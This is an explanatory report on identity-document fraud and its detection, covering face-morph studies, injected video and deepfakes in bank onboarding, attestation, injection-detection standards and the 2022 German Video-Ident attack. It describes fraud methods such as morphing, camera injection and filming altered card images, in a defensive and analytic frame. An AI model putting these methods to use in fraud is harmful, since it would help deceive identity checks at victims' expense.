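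For the paired-photo test, the team photographed 48 people in a studio and, on a different day, at a real automated border gate. An expert matched people by age, sex and appearance, and the team blended their photos in equal parts. Two specialists then removed visible flaws, such as double irises, from a second version of each morph. The team also printed and scanned the photos. Participants saw a trusted photo beside an unknown one and answered "bona fide" or "morphed". Each participant judged 400 pairs and could zoom in and take breaks. The single-photo test had 180 pictures, based on 30 people from an older research collection.

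Godage and colleagues define accuracy as the average of the share of morphs that a person catches and the share of genuine photos that the person accepts:

accuracy = ((1 − miss rate) + (1 − false alarm rate)) ÷ 2

Guessing at random or calling every photo a morph scores about 50% by this measure. The professionals averaged 64.1% on pairs and 59.0% on single photos.

| Line of work | People (pairs) | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on single photos |
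|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 44 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 40 | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 30 | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 150 | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| ID experts at embassies, police and other offices | 53 | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Document examiners, first line | 38 | 60.8% | 57.6% |
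| Students | 103 | 56.9% | not tested |

The table leaves out 84 professionals in other jobs. The paper reports the same two averages for them as for the border guards, so one pair may be a copying error.

Scores varied far more between individuals than between professions. On pairs, the weakest professional scored 19.75% and the strongest 99.5%. Twelve of the 44 face comparison experts scored above 90%, but at least one scored below 24%. Among the case handlers, who decide on passport and visa applications, 11 scored above 90% and about a quarter scored below 50%. An applicant's chance of getting a morphed photo accepted would therefore depend greatly on which case handler reviewed it.

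On single photos, the best score was 85%. Even the face comparison experts scored eight points lower without the trusted photo, so both people and software do better at comparing a photo with a trusted one than at searching a single photo for traces of morphing.

### Training, talent and practice

Long training in comparing faces made little difference to the scores.

| Training in face comparison | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on single photos |
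|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 58.0% |
| Under 6 months | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| 6 to 12 months | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| 1 to 3 years | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| 3 to 5 years | 61.1% | 57.7% |
| Over 5 years | 62.5% | 56.9% |

Godage and colleagues found no significant differences between groups with different lengths of training on pairs of photos. On single photos, the differences had a p-value of 0.018, which many researchers would call significant, but the group with the longest training scored lowest, so the result is little evidence that longer training helps. Training in document examination made no clear difference in either task.

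So the face comparison experts' lead must come from something other than years of courses. They may practise more, or their agencies may have hired people who were already good at it. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde told the May workshop that border agencies should put "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise unfamiliar faces, at the front of the line. Godage's group had 23 super-recognisers among its participants but left their results for a later study.

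Short training has also had weak results. In Robertson's research, people who had not heard of morphs accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends as matches for the fraudster, and explaining morphs to them improved this by only about 10%. In 2019, Kramer and colleagues tried a training session with higher-quality morphs. According to Godage's team, the session brought no discernible gain, group averages on pairs were only 52% and 56%, and software did better than people on single photos. In 2021, Nightingale and colleagues found that training raised online crowd workers' success rate on single photos from 58.3% to 59.2%.

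An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2021) had a much more encouraging result. Fourteen people who were extremely familiar with morphs, including ID experts in border control, scored 97% on single photos, compared with 79% for inexperienced viewers. Close experience with morphs may therefore help where general training in faces does not. However, the group was small, and the test contained five morphs for every genuine photo.

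Participants in the 2022 study also improved during the pairs task, with average accuracy rising from 57.5% on the first hundred pairs to 63.0%, 66.4% and 69.5% on the next three sets of a hundred. The researchers take this as a sign that training built around many examples would work. They saw no comparable improvement on single photos.

The study can't show whether officers find morphs harder to detect in faces of races other than their own, although people generally find such faces harder to tell apart. Of the 48 people in the paired photos, 28 were white, 12 South Asian, five Middle Eastern and three Chinese. Most participants came from European countries, and the team recorded where they worked but not their ethnicity.

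### People against four algorithms

Godage and colleagues ran two differential and two single-image algorithms on their photos. The table shows results for morphs before retouching, with accuracy calculated from the two error rates.

| Photos | Who or what judged them | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital pairs | Deep Feature Difference | 0% | 4% | 98% |
| Digital pairs | LBP-SVM | 0% | 100% | 50% |
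| Digital pairs | Professionals | 39% | 37% | 62% |
| Single, digital | Ensemble features | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Single, digital | Hybrid features | 3% | 77% | 60% |
| Single, digital | Professionals | 38% | 45% | 58% |
| Single, printed and scanned | Ensemble features | 37% | 37% | 63% |
| Single, printed and scanned | Hybrid features | 3% | 80% | 58% |
| Single, printed and scanned | Professionals | 32% | 60% | 54% |

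Deep Feature Difference, which subtracts the face recognition vectors of the two photos, was far better than the average professional. Retouching barely affected it. On the hardest morphs, which the team had retouched, printed and scanned, it still missed none and wrongly flagged 6% of genuine photos. A few of the professionals matched it, but an agency would first have to identify them. The other differential algorithm, LBP-SVM, relies on texture and classified every photo as a morph, so an agency that chose it would have been worse off than with its own staff.

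The software's lead on single photos is much smaller. For Hybrid features, the paper lists an accuracy of 73% on digital photos, but the error rates it reports give only 60%, about two percentage points above the professionals. That algorithm caught nearly all the morphs but also flagged three-quarters of the genuine photos. Ensemble features did better, but still wrongly flagged 30% of genuine photos, too many for any passport office to use. These algorithms date from 2020 or earlier, and single-image detectors have improved since, as the iMARS results suggest.

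Printing and scanning the photos affected people much as it had affected the software in NIST's 2020 test. The professionals missed fewer morphs, but their false alarm rate rose from 45% to 60%. They became more suspicious of all scanned photos but no better at telling which were morphs.

People and software worked separately in this study, so it gives no measure of how well an examiner does after seeing a detector's score.

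### A test made mostly of morphs

A passport officer may go years without receiving a morph, but researchers often give people equal numbers of morphs and genuine photos, as Nightingale's and Kramer's teams did. Godage and colleagues used a higher proportion of morphs, which appeared in 384 of their 400 pairs and made up 120 of their 180 single photos.

The proportion of morphs would matter less if the study had scored everyone by its own formula, but the published averages seem to be plain percentages of correct answers. On single photos, the professionals' error rates imply an accuracy of 59.0% by plain counting and 56% by the formula, and the paper reports 59.0%. With plain counting, answering "morphed" every time would have scored 67% on single photos, well above the professionals' average, and 96% on pairs.

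This problem doesn't affect the average for pairs, because the professionals' misses and false alarms were about equally common and both scoring methods give about 63%. The improvement with practice is less certain. Participants saw their scores as they went along, and anyone who noticed that the score rose with each "morphed" answer could have improved by giving that answer more often. The team used the 16 genuine pairs to identify and exclude people who clicked at random or kept repeating one answer, but someone with a milder bias towards "morphed" would have passed.

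Suppose one application in 10,000 contains a morph, and an officer judges each digital photo with the professionals' average error rates. For every 10,000 applications, the officer would flag about 4,500 genuine applicants and have a 62% chance of catching the morph. No office flags that many people, so real officers must demand much stronger evidence before they act, and they probably miss far more than 38% of morphs. The professionals in the 2022 study distinguished morphs from genuine photos poorly, but they knew to look for them, so the study can't show how many morphs professionals catch in ordinary work, when they expect almost every photo to be genuine.

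Some participants may also have tried harder than usual because they knew they were being observed, and others less hard because no real case depended on their answers, as Godage and colleagues acknowledge. An agency could get a better estimate by slipping known morphs into its normal workload and counting how many its staff report.

### What to do with a flag

Ngan and Grother advise agencies to match the threshold to what the review team can handle. A hypothetical office that receives 20,000 photos a day and can investigate 50 would have to keep its false alarm rate near 0.25%, close to the 0.3% in NIST's main results table. At a false alarm rate of 1%, which is also used in published results, it would have 200 cases a day. Where an agency has reason to expect more fraud, Ngan and Grother suggest lowering the threshold and paying for the extra investigators.

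Their steps for investigators include looking for smudges and checking metadata. After a single-image detector flags a renewal application, the investigator also retrieves all earlier photos of the claimed applicant. Each can serve as the trusted photo for a differential detector or an ordinary matcher. If doubts remain, the office rejects the application, keeps the documents as evidence, and asks for a new photo.

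A search of the whole photo database can also help, and many passport offices already have the software. For a genuine renewal, the search should return the applicant's earlier photos with very high scores. For a morph, it may return two different people, both with scores that are high but lower than usual. If Dana has never had a passport and applies for one with the morph, a fairly strong match with Clara would be suspicious, because a first-time applicant should match nobody.

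At a border, the officer can take the traveller aside and collect a better photo. The investigator then has the passport photo M, the gate's photo X and the new photo Y, and compares them in pairs. Normally the scores S rise in this order:

S(M, X) < S(M, Y) < S(X, Y)

The gate photo (X) and the new photo (Y) show the same person on the same day, so they should match each other better than either matches the passport photo (M). Y is clearer than X, so it should match M better than X does. If the score between M and Y is still far below the normal range for one person, and the passport is only a year or two old, ageing is an unlikely explanation and a morph becomes more likely, though an injury or plastic surgery could also lower the score. To judge what is normal, the agency needs records of how its own matcher scores genuine travellers under its own conditions.

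Fingerprints may settle the question faster. Some passports store them, and officials usually collect them in person. If Clara gave hers when she applied, Dana's won't match, however good the photo is.

Most of these steps give the investigator evidence that the participants in the 2022 study didn't have. The participants' poor average is therefore a reason not to rely on a glance at the photo, but it is weak evidence of how well a full investigation would work. The Norwegian ID Centre has developed training in morph detection for government staff who have to judge photos.

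Investigations start from a flag, so they reveal nothing about the morphs that a detector missed. Australia's Department of Home Affairs partly addresses this in its mobile visa application. Prince describes in *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* how staff review riskier applicants and also sample cases on both sides of the threshold that would normally go unreviewed. A random sample of accepted photos can reveal a common type of miss. But the sample would have to be very large to find attacks that occur once in 10,000 applications, and reviewers would need a better method than looking for smudges.

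### Taking the photo where staff can see it

Clara cannot submit a morph if the passport office takes the photo itself, as Ngan and Grother recommend. Kiosks in German municipal offices photograph passport applicants and check for presentation attacks on the face and fingerprints. Without such a check, an unattended kiosk could photograph a tablet displaying a morph, even if its software were secure.

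Remote capture is harder to control. Australia requires a live photo in its visa application, but some applicants have got round the rule. Prince's department suspects that travel or immigration agents, paid to help with electronic visas, were responsible in most cases. An honest applicant might not know that the agent had broken the rule, so a bad photo does not by itself prove that the applicant committed fraud.

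Trusted capture also helps at the next renewal, because an office that holds a photo taken by its own staff can use a differential detector instead of searching a single picture for traces of morphing. But the office still has to know who it is photographing. Panellists at an iMARS event argued that other identity documents need the same protection as passports, since someone who gets false information into a weaker document can use it to apply for a stronger one.

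Changing how an office takes photos does not affect the passports it has already issued. A passport issued with a morphed photo on the last day of the old rules can remain valid for up to ten years, so border agencies will need differential detectors, and people to investigate what the detectors flag, for at least that long.

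## Video injected behind the camera and AI-generated faces

In June 2026 an Amsterdam court convicted a 34-year-old man of using manipulated images to open 47 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. According to Security.nl's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, the court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000. Criminals used some of the accounts to collect money from people they had phoned while posing as bank staff.

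Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) describes the identity check the man got past. Applicants submit a photo of a passport or identity card, then take a selfie to show that the document is theirs. The bank began to investigate in May 2025 after what prosecutors call an "internal signal". Security.nl's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* reports that someone had opened an account with a woman's passport and a man's selfie. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, by the training company Brightside, credits a human reviewer with noticing the mismatch, but the prosecutors do not say whether a person or a program raised the signal.

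Spotting that mismatch took no forensic skill, but the account had already been opened. Other evidence came from comparing applications. The court noted that the face shape, hair and beard in the selfies matched the defendant's, and that the backgrounds showed places where he had stayed in three countries. The investigation continues, and police arrested a second suspect, aged 38, on 28 October 2026, according to Blik op nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten*.

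Prosecutors said false biometric data had been "injected" into the system. Brightside points out that public reports don't show whether the man uploaded the selfies as files or fed them in as if they came from the camera. A bank can stop uploads by requiring live capture, but it needs other defences against a false camera.

### A real camera and a real face are separate questions

Injected video bypasses the phone's camera, so it may contain none of the traces of paper, screens or silicone that PAD software looks for. The software's result can be correct, with nobody holding up a photo or wearing a mask, and the attacker can still get in.

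Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, warns that attackers can also inject genuine images or video of an identity-theft victim, and that these can pass image analysis. A bank therefore has to check both whether the video came from the real camera during this session and whether the face is synthetic. A synthetic face, often called a deepfake, is one that software generated or altered.

| | Output of the real camera | Injected video |
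|---|---|---|
| Genuine face | An honest customer | A stolen recording of the victim |
| Synthetic face | An AI-generated video shown on a screen | A face swap during a live call |

In 2026, police in Ahmedabad, India, described a gang that used AI to turn victims' photos into videos. According to NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted*, the gang showed the videos to the cameras of kits for Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Because the videos were shown to a real camera, this was a presentation attack, and a good liveness check might have caught the screen without recognising that the face was synthetic.

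A Spanish case from August 2026 combined a synthetic face with injection. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* reports that a man in Murcia joined video calls with a company that issues electronic signature certificates, while software changed his face to match the photo on a forged identity card. Police say he made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 people. During one call the software lagged, and the company's staff saw his real face for about a second. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* describes the method as camera injection.

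The staff could hardly have missed the lag, so the case is weak evidence of whether they could spot a face swap that works. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) also reports that the company had flagged a string of suspicious requests, and that police haven't said how many attempts succeeded. A 2022 demonstration had already deceived trained agents on German video calls.

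### Checking the phone, the app and the camera

Device attestation gives a server evidence about the phone at the other end. In a simple version:

1. The server sends the phone a random number that is valid once and only for a short time.
2. Secure hardware in the phone signs the number together with a description of the phone's state, such as whether its operating system has been modified. The private key used for signing never leaves the hardware.
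3. The server checks the signature against a certificate from the phone's manufacturer and confirms that the number is the one it sent.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old answer. App attestation adds evidence that the request comes from the bank's own app and not from an altered copy. Apple and Google offer app attestation services to developers.

Attestation describes the phone and the app, but it doesn't by itself prove that a particular image came from the camera sensor. Signed capture ties the evidence to the image. The camera, or protected software close to it, reduces the picture to a short fingerprint called a hash, H, and signs it:

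signature = Sign(private key, H(image, random number, time))

If anyone later changes a single pixel, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. Ordinary compression or cropping has the same effect, so the phone must sign the final version or send the original along with it. The signature protects the image only from the moment of signing, so an attacker who can replace the image before then will get a valid signature for a false picture.

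A photo with a valid signature can still show a tablet playing a deepfake. Signed capture therefore works best alongside presentation attack detection (PAD), because it forces attackers to show the fake to the camera instead of injecting it, and PAD can then examine it.

Some honest customers can't supply this evidence because their phones are old or modified, and many web browsers offer no comparable proof. A bank that rejects everyone without attestation will turn these people away, but if it accepts them without further checks, attackers will omit attestation too. It could instead send them to a branch or ask for stronger evidence, which costs more but doesn't treat missing attestation as proof of fraud.

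An app can try to detect a virtual camera by checking the camera's reported name and properties, or by checking whether the video behaves like a physical camera's. For example, the view should shift at the same moment the phone's motion sensor registers a movement. These checks are not conclusive, because a capable attacker may be able to imitate what the software expects. Their value depends partly on how often the developer updates them.

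Unpredictable challenges tie the video to the session. Suppose the app flashes six colours on the screen, choosing each at random from four. A recording made earlier would contain the right sequence with a probability of:

(1/4)⁶ = 1/4,096

That calculation applies to recordings. In a live face swap, the attacker can turn his head when asked, and the software moves the false face with him. Coloured light is harder to fake because the software has to add the right reflections to the false face almost at once. A strict time limit makes this harder still, but it will also reject some honest customers with slow phones or poor connections.

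### What CEN/TS 18099 tests

Laboratories had an ISO standard for testing PAD long before they had one for injection. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) explains that ISO/IEC identifies nine points where someone can attack a biometric system, but that its PAD standards cover only the first, the presentation to the sensor. The European specification covers the second, where an attacker replaces the captured sample before the system extracts the facial features.

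CEN divides each attack into a method and an instrument. The method is the way the attacker gets data into the system, such as a virtual webcam, and the instrument is the false sample, such as a deepfake video. Some defences target the method, such as checking for a virtual camera, and others target the instrument, such as looking for traces of a face swap. An attack type is one method combined with one kind of instrument, so catching a deepfake sent through one virtual camera does not show that a product would catch the same deepfake sent another way.

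Testers can evaluate the injection detector alone or the full system, including face comparison. They must also test it with genuine users. The specification sets out levels of difficulty and rates attacks by factors such as the time, expertise, equipment and product knowledge they require. The result depends on whether testers find and exploit a weakness and how hard that was. This resembles a security evaluation more than the large photo tests that NIST runs.

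The specification excludes presentation attacks, so a bank still needs a separate PAD test. It also excludes the evaluation of secure hardware and other cryptographic mechanisms, so a system could pass even if an attacker can extract the key that a phone uses for attestation or signed capture. Nor does the specification cover fakes that a system rejects for poor quality.

Companies have begun to advertise results. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the company's product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing and wrongly rejected 1.3% of genuine users. These results are encouraging, but calculating an upper limit on the true miss rate requires the number of independent attacks, not how long the testers worked. The laboratory iBeta now offers tests up to level 3 on several platforms, according to Biometric Update.

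The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in mid-2026. A joint group of security and biometrics specialists is writing it because injection involves both fields, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. The group circulated the first working draft in April 2025, according to ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025). Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* says the new standard builds on the European one and will probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block.

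CEN approved its own specification for an initial three years, ending in late 2027, around the time ISO/IEC plans to publish. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* reports that the FIDO Alliance has added requirements covering injection attacks to its biometric certification. ISO also has a separate early-stage project on measuring how well biometric deepfake detectors perform.

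### Traces of a generated face

Deepfake detectors check whether the face is synthetic. Many are neural networks trained on labelled real and fake images, much like passive PAD, but they look for traces left by the generating software.

Many image generators build a picture on a coarse grid and then enlarge it. Enlarging it computes several neighbouring pixels from the same few numbers, so those pixels can follow a more regular pattern than in a photo. A face swap has to join the new face to the old head, and the skin tone, sharpness or noise may change at the join. In a video, a detector can look for features that flicker between frames, or for lips that don't match the speech.

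Compression removes much of this evidence. JPEG divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of some step q:

stored value = q × round(c ÷ q)

Compression can erase the traces a generator leaves, because it divides the strength of each pattern in an image by a step size and rounds the result. If a generator leaves a fine pattern of strength 3 where a real photo would have none, and the step is 10, then 3 ÷ 10 rounds to zero and the trace disappears. Compression uses large steps for fine patterns because people hardly notice the loss, and many of the traces are in those patterns. Video compression discards detail in a similar way and fills in parts of each frame from other frames.

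*FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) tested twelve image detectors on frames from generated video. Ten did worse on the frames than on images. The AUC of one, NPR, which examines the relationships between neighbouring pixels, fell from 0.92 to 0.55, close to guessing. The other two detectors improved slightly but stayed below 0.60. Compression probably explains only part of the decline, because video generators may also leave different traces from those the detectors learned to recognise in generated images.

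Even without compression, detectors can miss fakes from a new generator, because these may lack the flaws that the detectors learned to find in an older generator's output. Like PAD detectors, deepfake detectors can learn shortcuts, such as a difference in colour or file quality between the real and fake training images. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) examines this problem by testing how much of each benchmark a general image encoder can solve without forensic training. It also cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

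### Error rates on real-world material

Tests on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of deepfakes that people shared on social media during 2024, showed a large gap between laboratory and real-world results. The AUC of open-source detectors fell by roughly half, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

Some of that gap came from poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) took one of the open-source methods, which adds a simple classifier to a general image encoder, and chose its training settings more carefully. The retrained detector reached 81% accuracy, nearly level with the best commercial detector.

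Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, generated more than 500,000 deepfake images to imitate real conditions. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested scored an AUC above 0.60, and the worst did no better than chance. JPEG compression and simple image enhancement made the results significantly worse. The study has ties to Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, but results from other benchmarks are broadly similar.

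The newest results are from October 2026. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on processed images of many subjects, not only faces. It compared ten visual detectors, which return a score, with multimodal language models, some built for image forensics.

| Test material | Detectors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | Three fine-tuned open-source models | 61% to 69% accuracy |
| *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | Best commercial detector | 82% accuracy |
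| *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | Retuned open-source method, 2025 | 81% accuracy |
| *WildAIGC-Bench* | Visual detectors, average | 72% missed, 12% false alarms |
| *WildAIGC-Bench* | Forensic language models, average | 61% missed, 18% false alarms |
| *WildAIGC-Bench* | General-purpose language models, average | 73% balanced accuracy |

The general-purpose models beat both kinds of specialist in balanced accuracy, which gives fakes and real images equal weight. The visual detectors scored 58% and the forensic language models 60%. The general-purpose models' advantage may be partly because they can use knowledge about the world. For example, the model Kimi flagged a cropped, fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. But a GPT model accepted the same picture because the light and terrain looked right.

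The visual detectors had performed well on eight other benchmarks, where the best of them averaged 95% balanced accuracy. On the new images, the share of fakes that each detector caught fell by 21 to 70 percentage points.

At these error rates, a flag is very weak evidence that an image is fake. The visual detectors flagged 27.6% of fakes and 11.6% of real images, so a fake was about 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as a real image. If one selfie in 1,000 were fake, about one in 420 flagged selfies would be fake. The forensic language models caught more fakes, but their false alarm rate was higher by an even larger factor, so their flags were slightly less informative.

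A bank should do better than this with its own selfies. It knows how its app processes images and can train a detector on the results, whereas social media platforms resize and compress pictures in many ways. Most of the faces it receives are also in similar poses. But it can't control which generator an attacker uses, and attackers can adapt. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which small computed changes to an image defeated detectors that had performed well.

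### People looking at synthetic faces

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers. People's average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%, so it was not clearly better than chance. Accuracy averaged 53% on images and 57% on video. Measures such as training with feedback or help from software raised the overall figure to about 65%. The studies varied widely in material and methods. The overall averages also include cloned voices and generated text, so the image and video figures are the relevant ones for face screening.

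Super-recognisers are better than most people at detecting AI-generated faces, though not good enough to work alone. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of super-recognisers and people with typical ability on faces from StyleGAN3, a generator released in 2021.

| Viewers | Synthetic faces identified, untrained | Synthetic faces identified after training |
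|---|---|---|
| Typical ability | 31% | 51% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% |

Untrained people in both groups mistook most of the synthetic faces for real. The training lasted about five minutes and pointed out common rendering mistakes, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. Training is worth trying because it produced a large gain for little effort, but trained super-recognisers still missed more than a third of the fakes. These percentages also don't count real faces mistaken for synthetic ones. Newer generators make fewer of the mistakes that the training covered.

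Specialists can do much better when they have time. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* concluded that commercial detectors were not yet as accurate as deepfake forensic analysts. An analyst who spends an hour on a political video can look for the original footage or check whether the event took place, but a bank's reviewer usually has a few minutes and a selfie that exists nowhere else.

The best commercial detector scored 82%, well above the 53% that people average on images, but nobody has shown that the two figures come from equally difficult material. On the available evidence, an ordinary reviewer looking at the same selfie is unlikely to catch a deepfake that a good detector missed. A reviewer can still catch a mismatch between the document and the selfie, such as a passport that shows a woman and a selfie that shows a man.

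### Judging provenance from the picture alone

Better eyesight or a better detector would not solve the problem of a stolen genuine recording. Suppose a victim's phone records a short selfie video, and an attacker later injects exactly the same file. The pixels are identical in both cases, so any reviewer or detector that sees only the pixels has to treat them alike. If a fraction f of such videos is flagged, the two error rates are:

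false alarm rate = f, and miss rate = 1 − f

The two rates always add up to 100%, so the check is no better than flagging videos at random. In practice, an injected copy may differ slightly from the original because the attacker has compressed it again. But legitimate apps also compress video, and a copy that wasn't recompressed would not have this difference.

A random challenge changes this, because the video then has to contain something that didn't exist before the session began. A reviewer needs the session record to use it, since a face lit red, then blue, then green looks the same whether the app displayed those colours in this session or in last week's. Attestation and signed capture also provide evidence that isn't in the picture, and software can check a signature far more reliably than a person can judge a face.

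Biometric Update reports that Victor Mendez of Verifyo argues for using cryptographic signatures and injection detection rather than relying on human review or liveness checks. His company has a commercial interest, but his argument holds for provenance. It is weaker for identity, because someone can use another person's passport with an unmodified phone and genuine camera output. A reviewer who compares their face with the passport photo may notice.

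Reviewers can also help by comparing applications, if the bank lets them see more than one at a time. In the Amsterdam case, selfies submitted under different names were linked by the same man's features and by the places where he had stayed. In Murcia, police traced more than 320 phone lines to 24 devices. A reviewer looking at any one of those applicants would have had no reason to suspect the phone, but a list of the other names used on it would have been hard to explain innocently.

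## Trained agents deceived on live video calls: Germany, 2022

German banks and insurers have identified new customers by video since about 2014, using a procedure called Video-Ident. In its classic form, the customer holds an identity card up to the camera and a trained agent inspects the card and the face. Some providers use software instead of an agent. On 10 August 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, announced the results of a demonstration by the security researcher Martin Tschirsich. *Praktischer Angriff auf Video-Ident* (Tschirsich, 2022) describes how he got past both the agent and the software versions with an altered picture of an identity card. By the time of the announcement, gematik, the national agency for digital health, had banned the procedure from the health network.

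People often rightly cite the case as a failure of human screening, but the break-in that made the news, into a patient's medical record, got past an automated check.

### What the agent had to check

BaFin, the German financial regulator, sets the rules for banks in *Circular 3/2017 (GW)* (2017). Only trained employees may conduct the call, and they must repeat their training at least once a year. The agent compares the customer's face with the photo on the card and checks at least three of the card's optical security features, chosen at random from different categories. These features include holograms, colour-changing ink and microlettering.

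The customer tilts the card, covers a randomly chosen part of it with a finger, and moves a hand across their face. The agent then enlarges stills from these movements and looks for flaws at the edges of the finger that might reveal an altered picture. The agent also varies the questions, partly to judge whether the customer's age and story are plausible. If the picture is poor or anything doesn't fit, the agent has to end the call.

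Software works alongside the agent. It reads the lines of characters printed for scanners, compares them with the rest of the card, and recalculates their check digits. To get a check digit, it multiplies the characters in turn by 7, 3 and 1, adds up the results, and keeps the last digit of the total. For a birth date of 12 April 1985, written 850412:

8×7 + 5×3 + 0×1 + 4×7 + 1×3 + 2×1 = 104, so the check digit is 4

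A forger who changed only the year to 1986 would need a 7. The circular also requires software to compare the security features with each other or with a reference database, but a provider can have the agent do this from still images instead.

### A real face with an altered card

Tschirsich combined parts of two or more genuine identity documents into one that existed only in the video. In one version, the card kept its owner's name but showed the caller's photo. In others, he changed the address, alone or together with the photo. He showed the altered picture on a screen, filmed the screen with his own camera and sent that video to the provider. This was therefore a presentation attack on the card rather than the face.

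The caller's face was real, so software that looked only for masks or deepfakes on the face would have found nothing. An agent who compared the face with the photo would have correctly concluded that they matched. Swapping the photo on the card removes the clue available in the Amsterdam bank case, where someone could notice that a man's selfie accompanied a woman's passport.

The table sets the circular's checks against a swapped photo.

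| Check | Who carries it out | Could it expose a swapped photo? |
|---|---|---|
| Face against the card's photo | Agent | No, both show the caller |
| Check digits and printed data | Software | No, these lines don't encode the photo |
| Three or more security features | Agent | Only if the alteration disturbs them |
| Main portrait against the holographic one | Software, or agent using stills | Yes, if the two portraits differ |
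| Finger over the card | Agent using enlarged stills | Yes, if the edges show flaws |
| Questions about age and purpose | Agent | Rarely, since the caller can prepare |

### Seven providers and an unknown number of attempts

Tschirsich obtained the medical record with the consent of a person with public health insurance, using their insurance number and brief access to their identity card. He applied in their name for an online account with the insurer and an electronic patient record. An automated video check accepted him. He then asked the person's doctors to add their files to the record, and obtained prescriptions, diagnoses, sick notes and original treatment documents. About 73 million people have public health insurance in Germany, and 29 of the 30 largest insurers offered video identification at the time.

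Tschirsich then deceived six more providers inside and outside Europe, and used false identities to create qualified electronic signatures, which are legally binding throughout the EU. The club put the total at six solutions in its statement. Secorvo, a German security consultancy, put it at seven, which fits Tschirsich's description better. Tschirsich does not name the providers.

At least one of the seven used a human agent. Tschirsich mentions this in passing because he also found a data leak during that identification that exposed other customers' loan contracts. The club's statement, *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident* (erdgeist, 2022), says the attack fooled "human operators and algorithms alike" but doesn't give separate numbers for the two either.

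Every attempt succeeded, according to Tschirsich, and the providers had no warning of when he would try. He doesn't give the number of attempts. If he made one at each of seven providers, and these were a random sample, the lowest success rate p reasonably compatible with the result would be:

p⁷ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 65%

That would be a very bad result for the industry, though he chose the providers and may have picked weak ones. The report establishes only one success against human agents, which by the same calculation is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. The case proves that this kind of attack can deceive a trained agent on a live call, but not how often it does.

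### Why nobody noticed

Tschirsich didn't interview the agents, so why they were deceived can only be inferred from what they could see and what their employers had them check. Most of an identity card's security features were designed for someone holding the card. An agent on a video call can't feel raised lettering or use an ultraviolet lamp, and Tschirsich adds that fine line patterns and microlettering don't show up in the video.

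A rough calculation supports him. An identity card is 85.6 mm wide, so if its width spans 1,000 pixels, a letter 0.2 mm high gets a little over two pixels. Compression then discards much of the remaining detail. In its circular, BaFin expects the picture to be good enough to judge such features, which seems optimistic for a customer's phone on a home connection.

Holograms are easier to see because they change as the card tilts. But Tschirsich found that providers checked whether a hologram appeared in the expected place and paid little or no attention to what it showed. German identity cards repeat the holder's portrait in a hologram, so comparing the two portraits might have exposed a swapped photo. BaFin requires banks to make this kind of comparison. Tschirsich doesn't say which providers worked under BaFin's rules, so it is unclear whether any of them broke the rules or whether the comparison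 failed.

Tschirsich used his right under data protection law to request several of the recordings. In one of them, he could see flaws that the alteration had left, but nobody had acted on them. He doesn't say whether an agent or a program had judged that call.

Inexperience with fraud is a less convincing explanation here than it was for morphs, which passport officers rarely see. Video identification providers have put their fraud rates at 5% to 10%, mostly because of repeat offenders. At those rates, an agent who handled 50 calls a day would see a few fraud attempts. Most of those attempts were probably much cruder than this attack, though, and practice at spotting a borrowed card may not help an agent spot an altered picture of a genuine one.

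Tschirsich's test doesn't show that software would have done better than the agents. An automated check accepted the same kind of manipulation in the medical record case, and software was also running during the calls with agents. A program that looked for signs of a filmed screen around the card, or compared the two portraits, might have caught some attempts. The test provides no miss rate for either people or software, and it included no genuine customers, so it can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

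### The industry's replies

Providers had argued for years that such attacks cost too much to be worthwhile. The provider IDnow made this point in 2018, after a university team working for the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had laid computer-generated holograms over video of fake cards. In 2021 two trade bodies told the telecoms regulator that manipulating the video made no economic sense as an attack.

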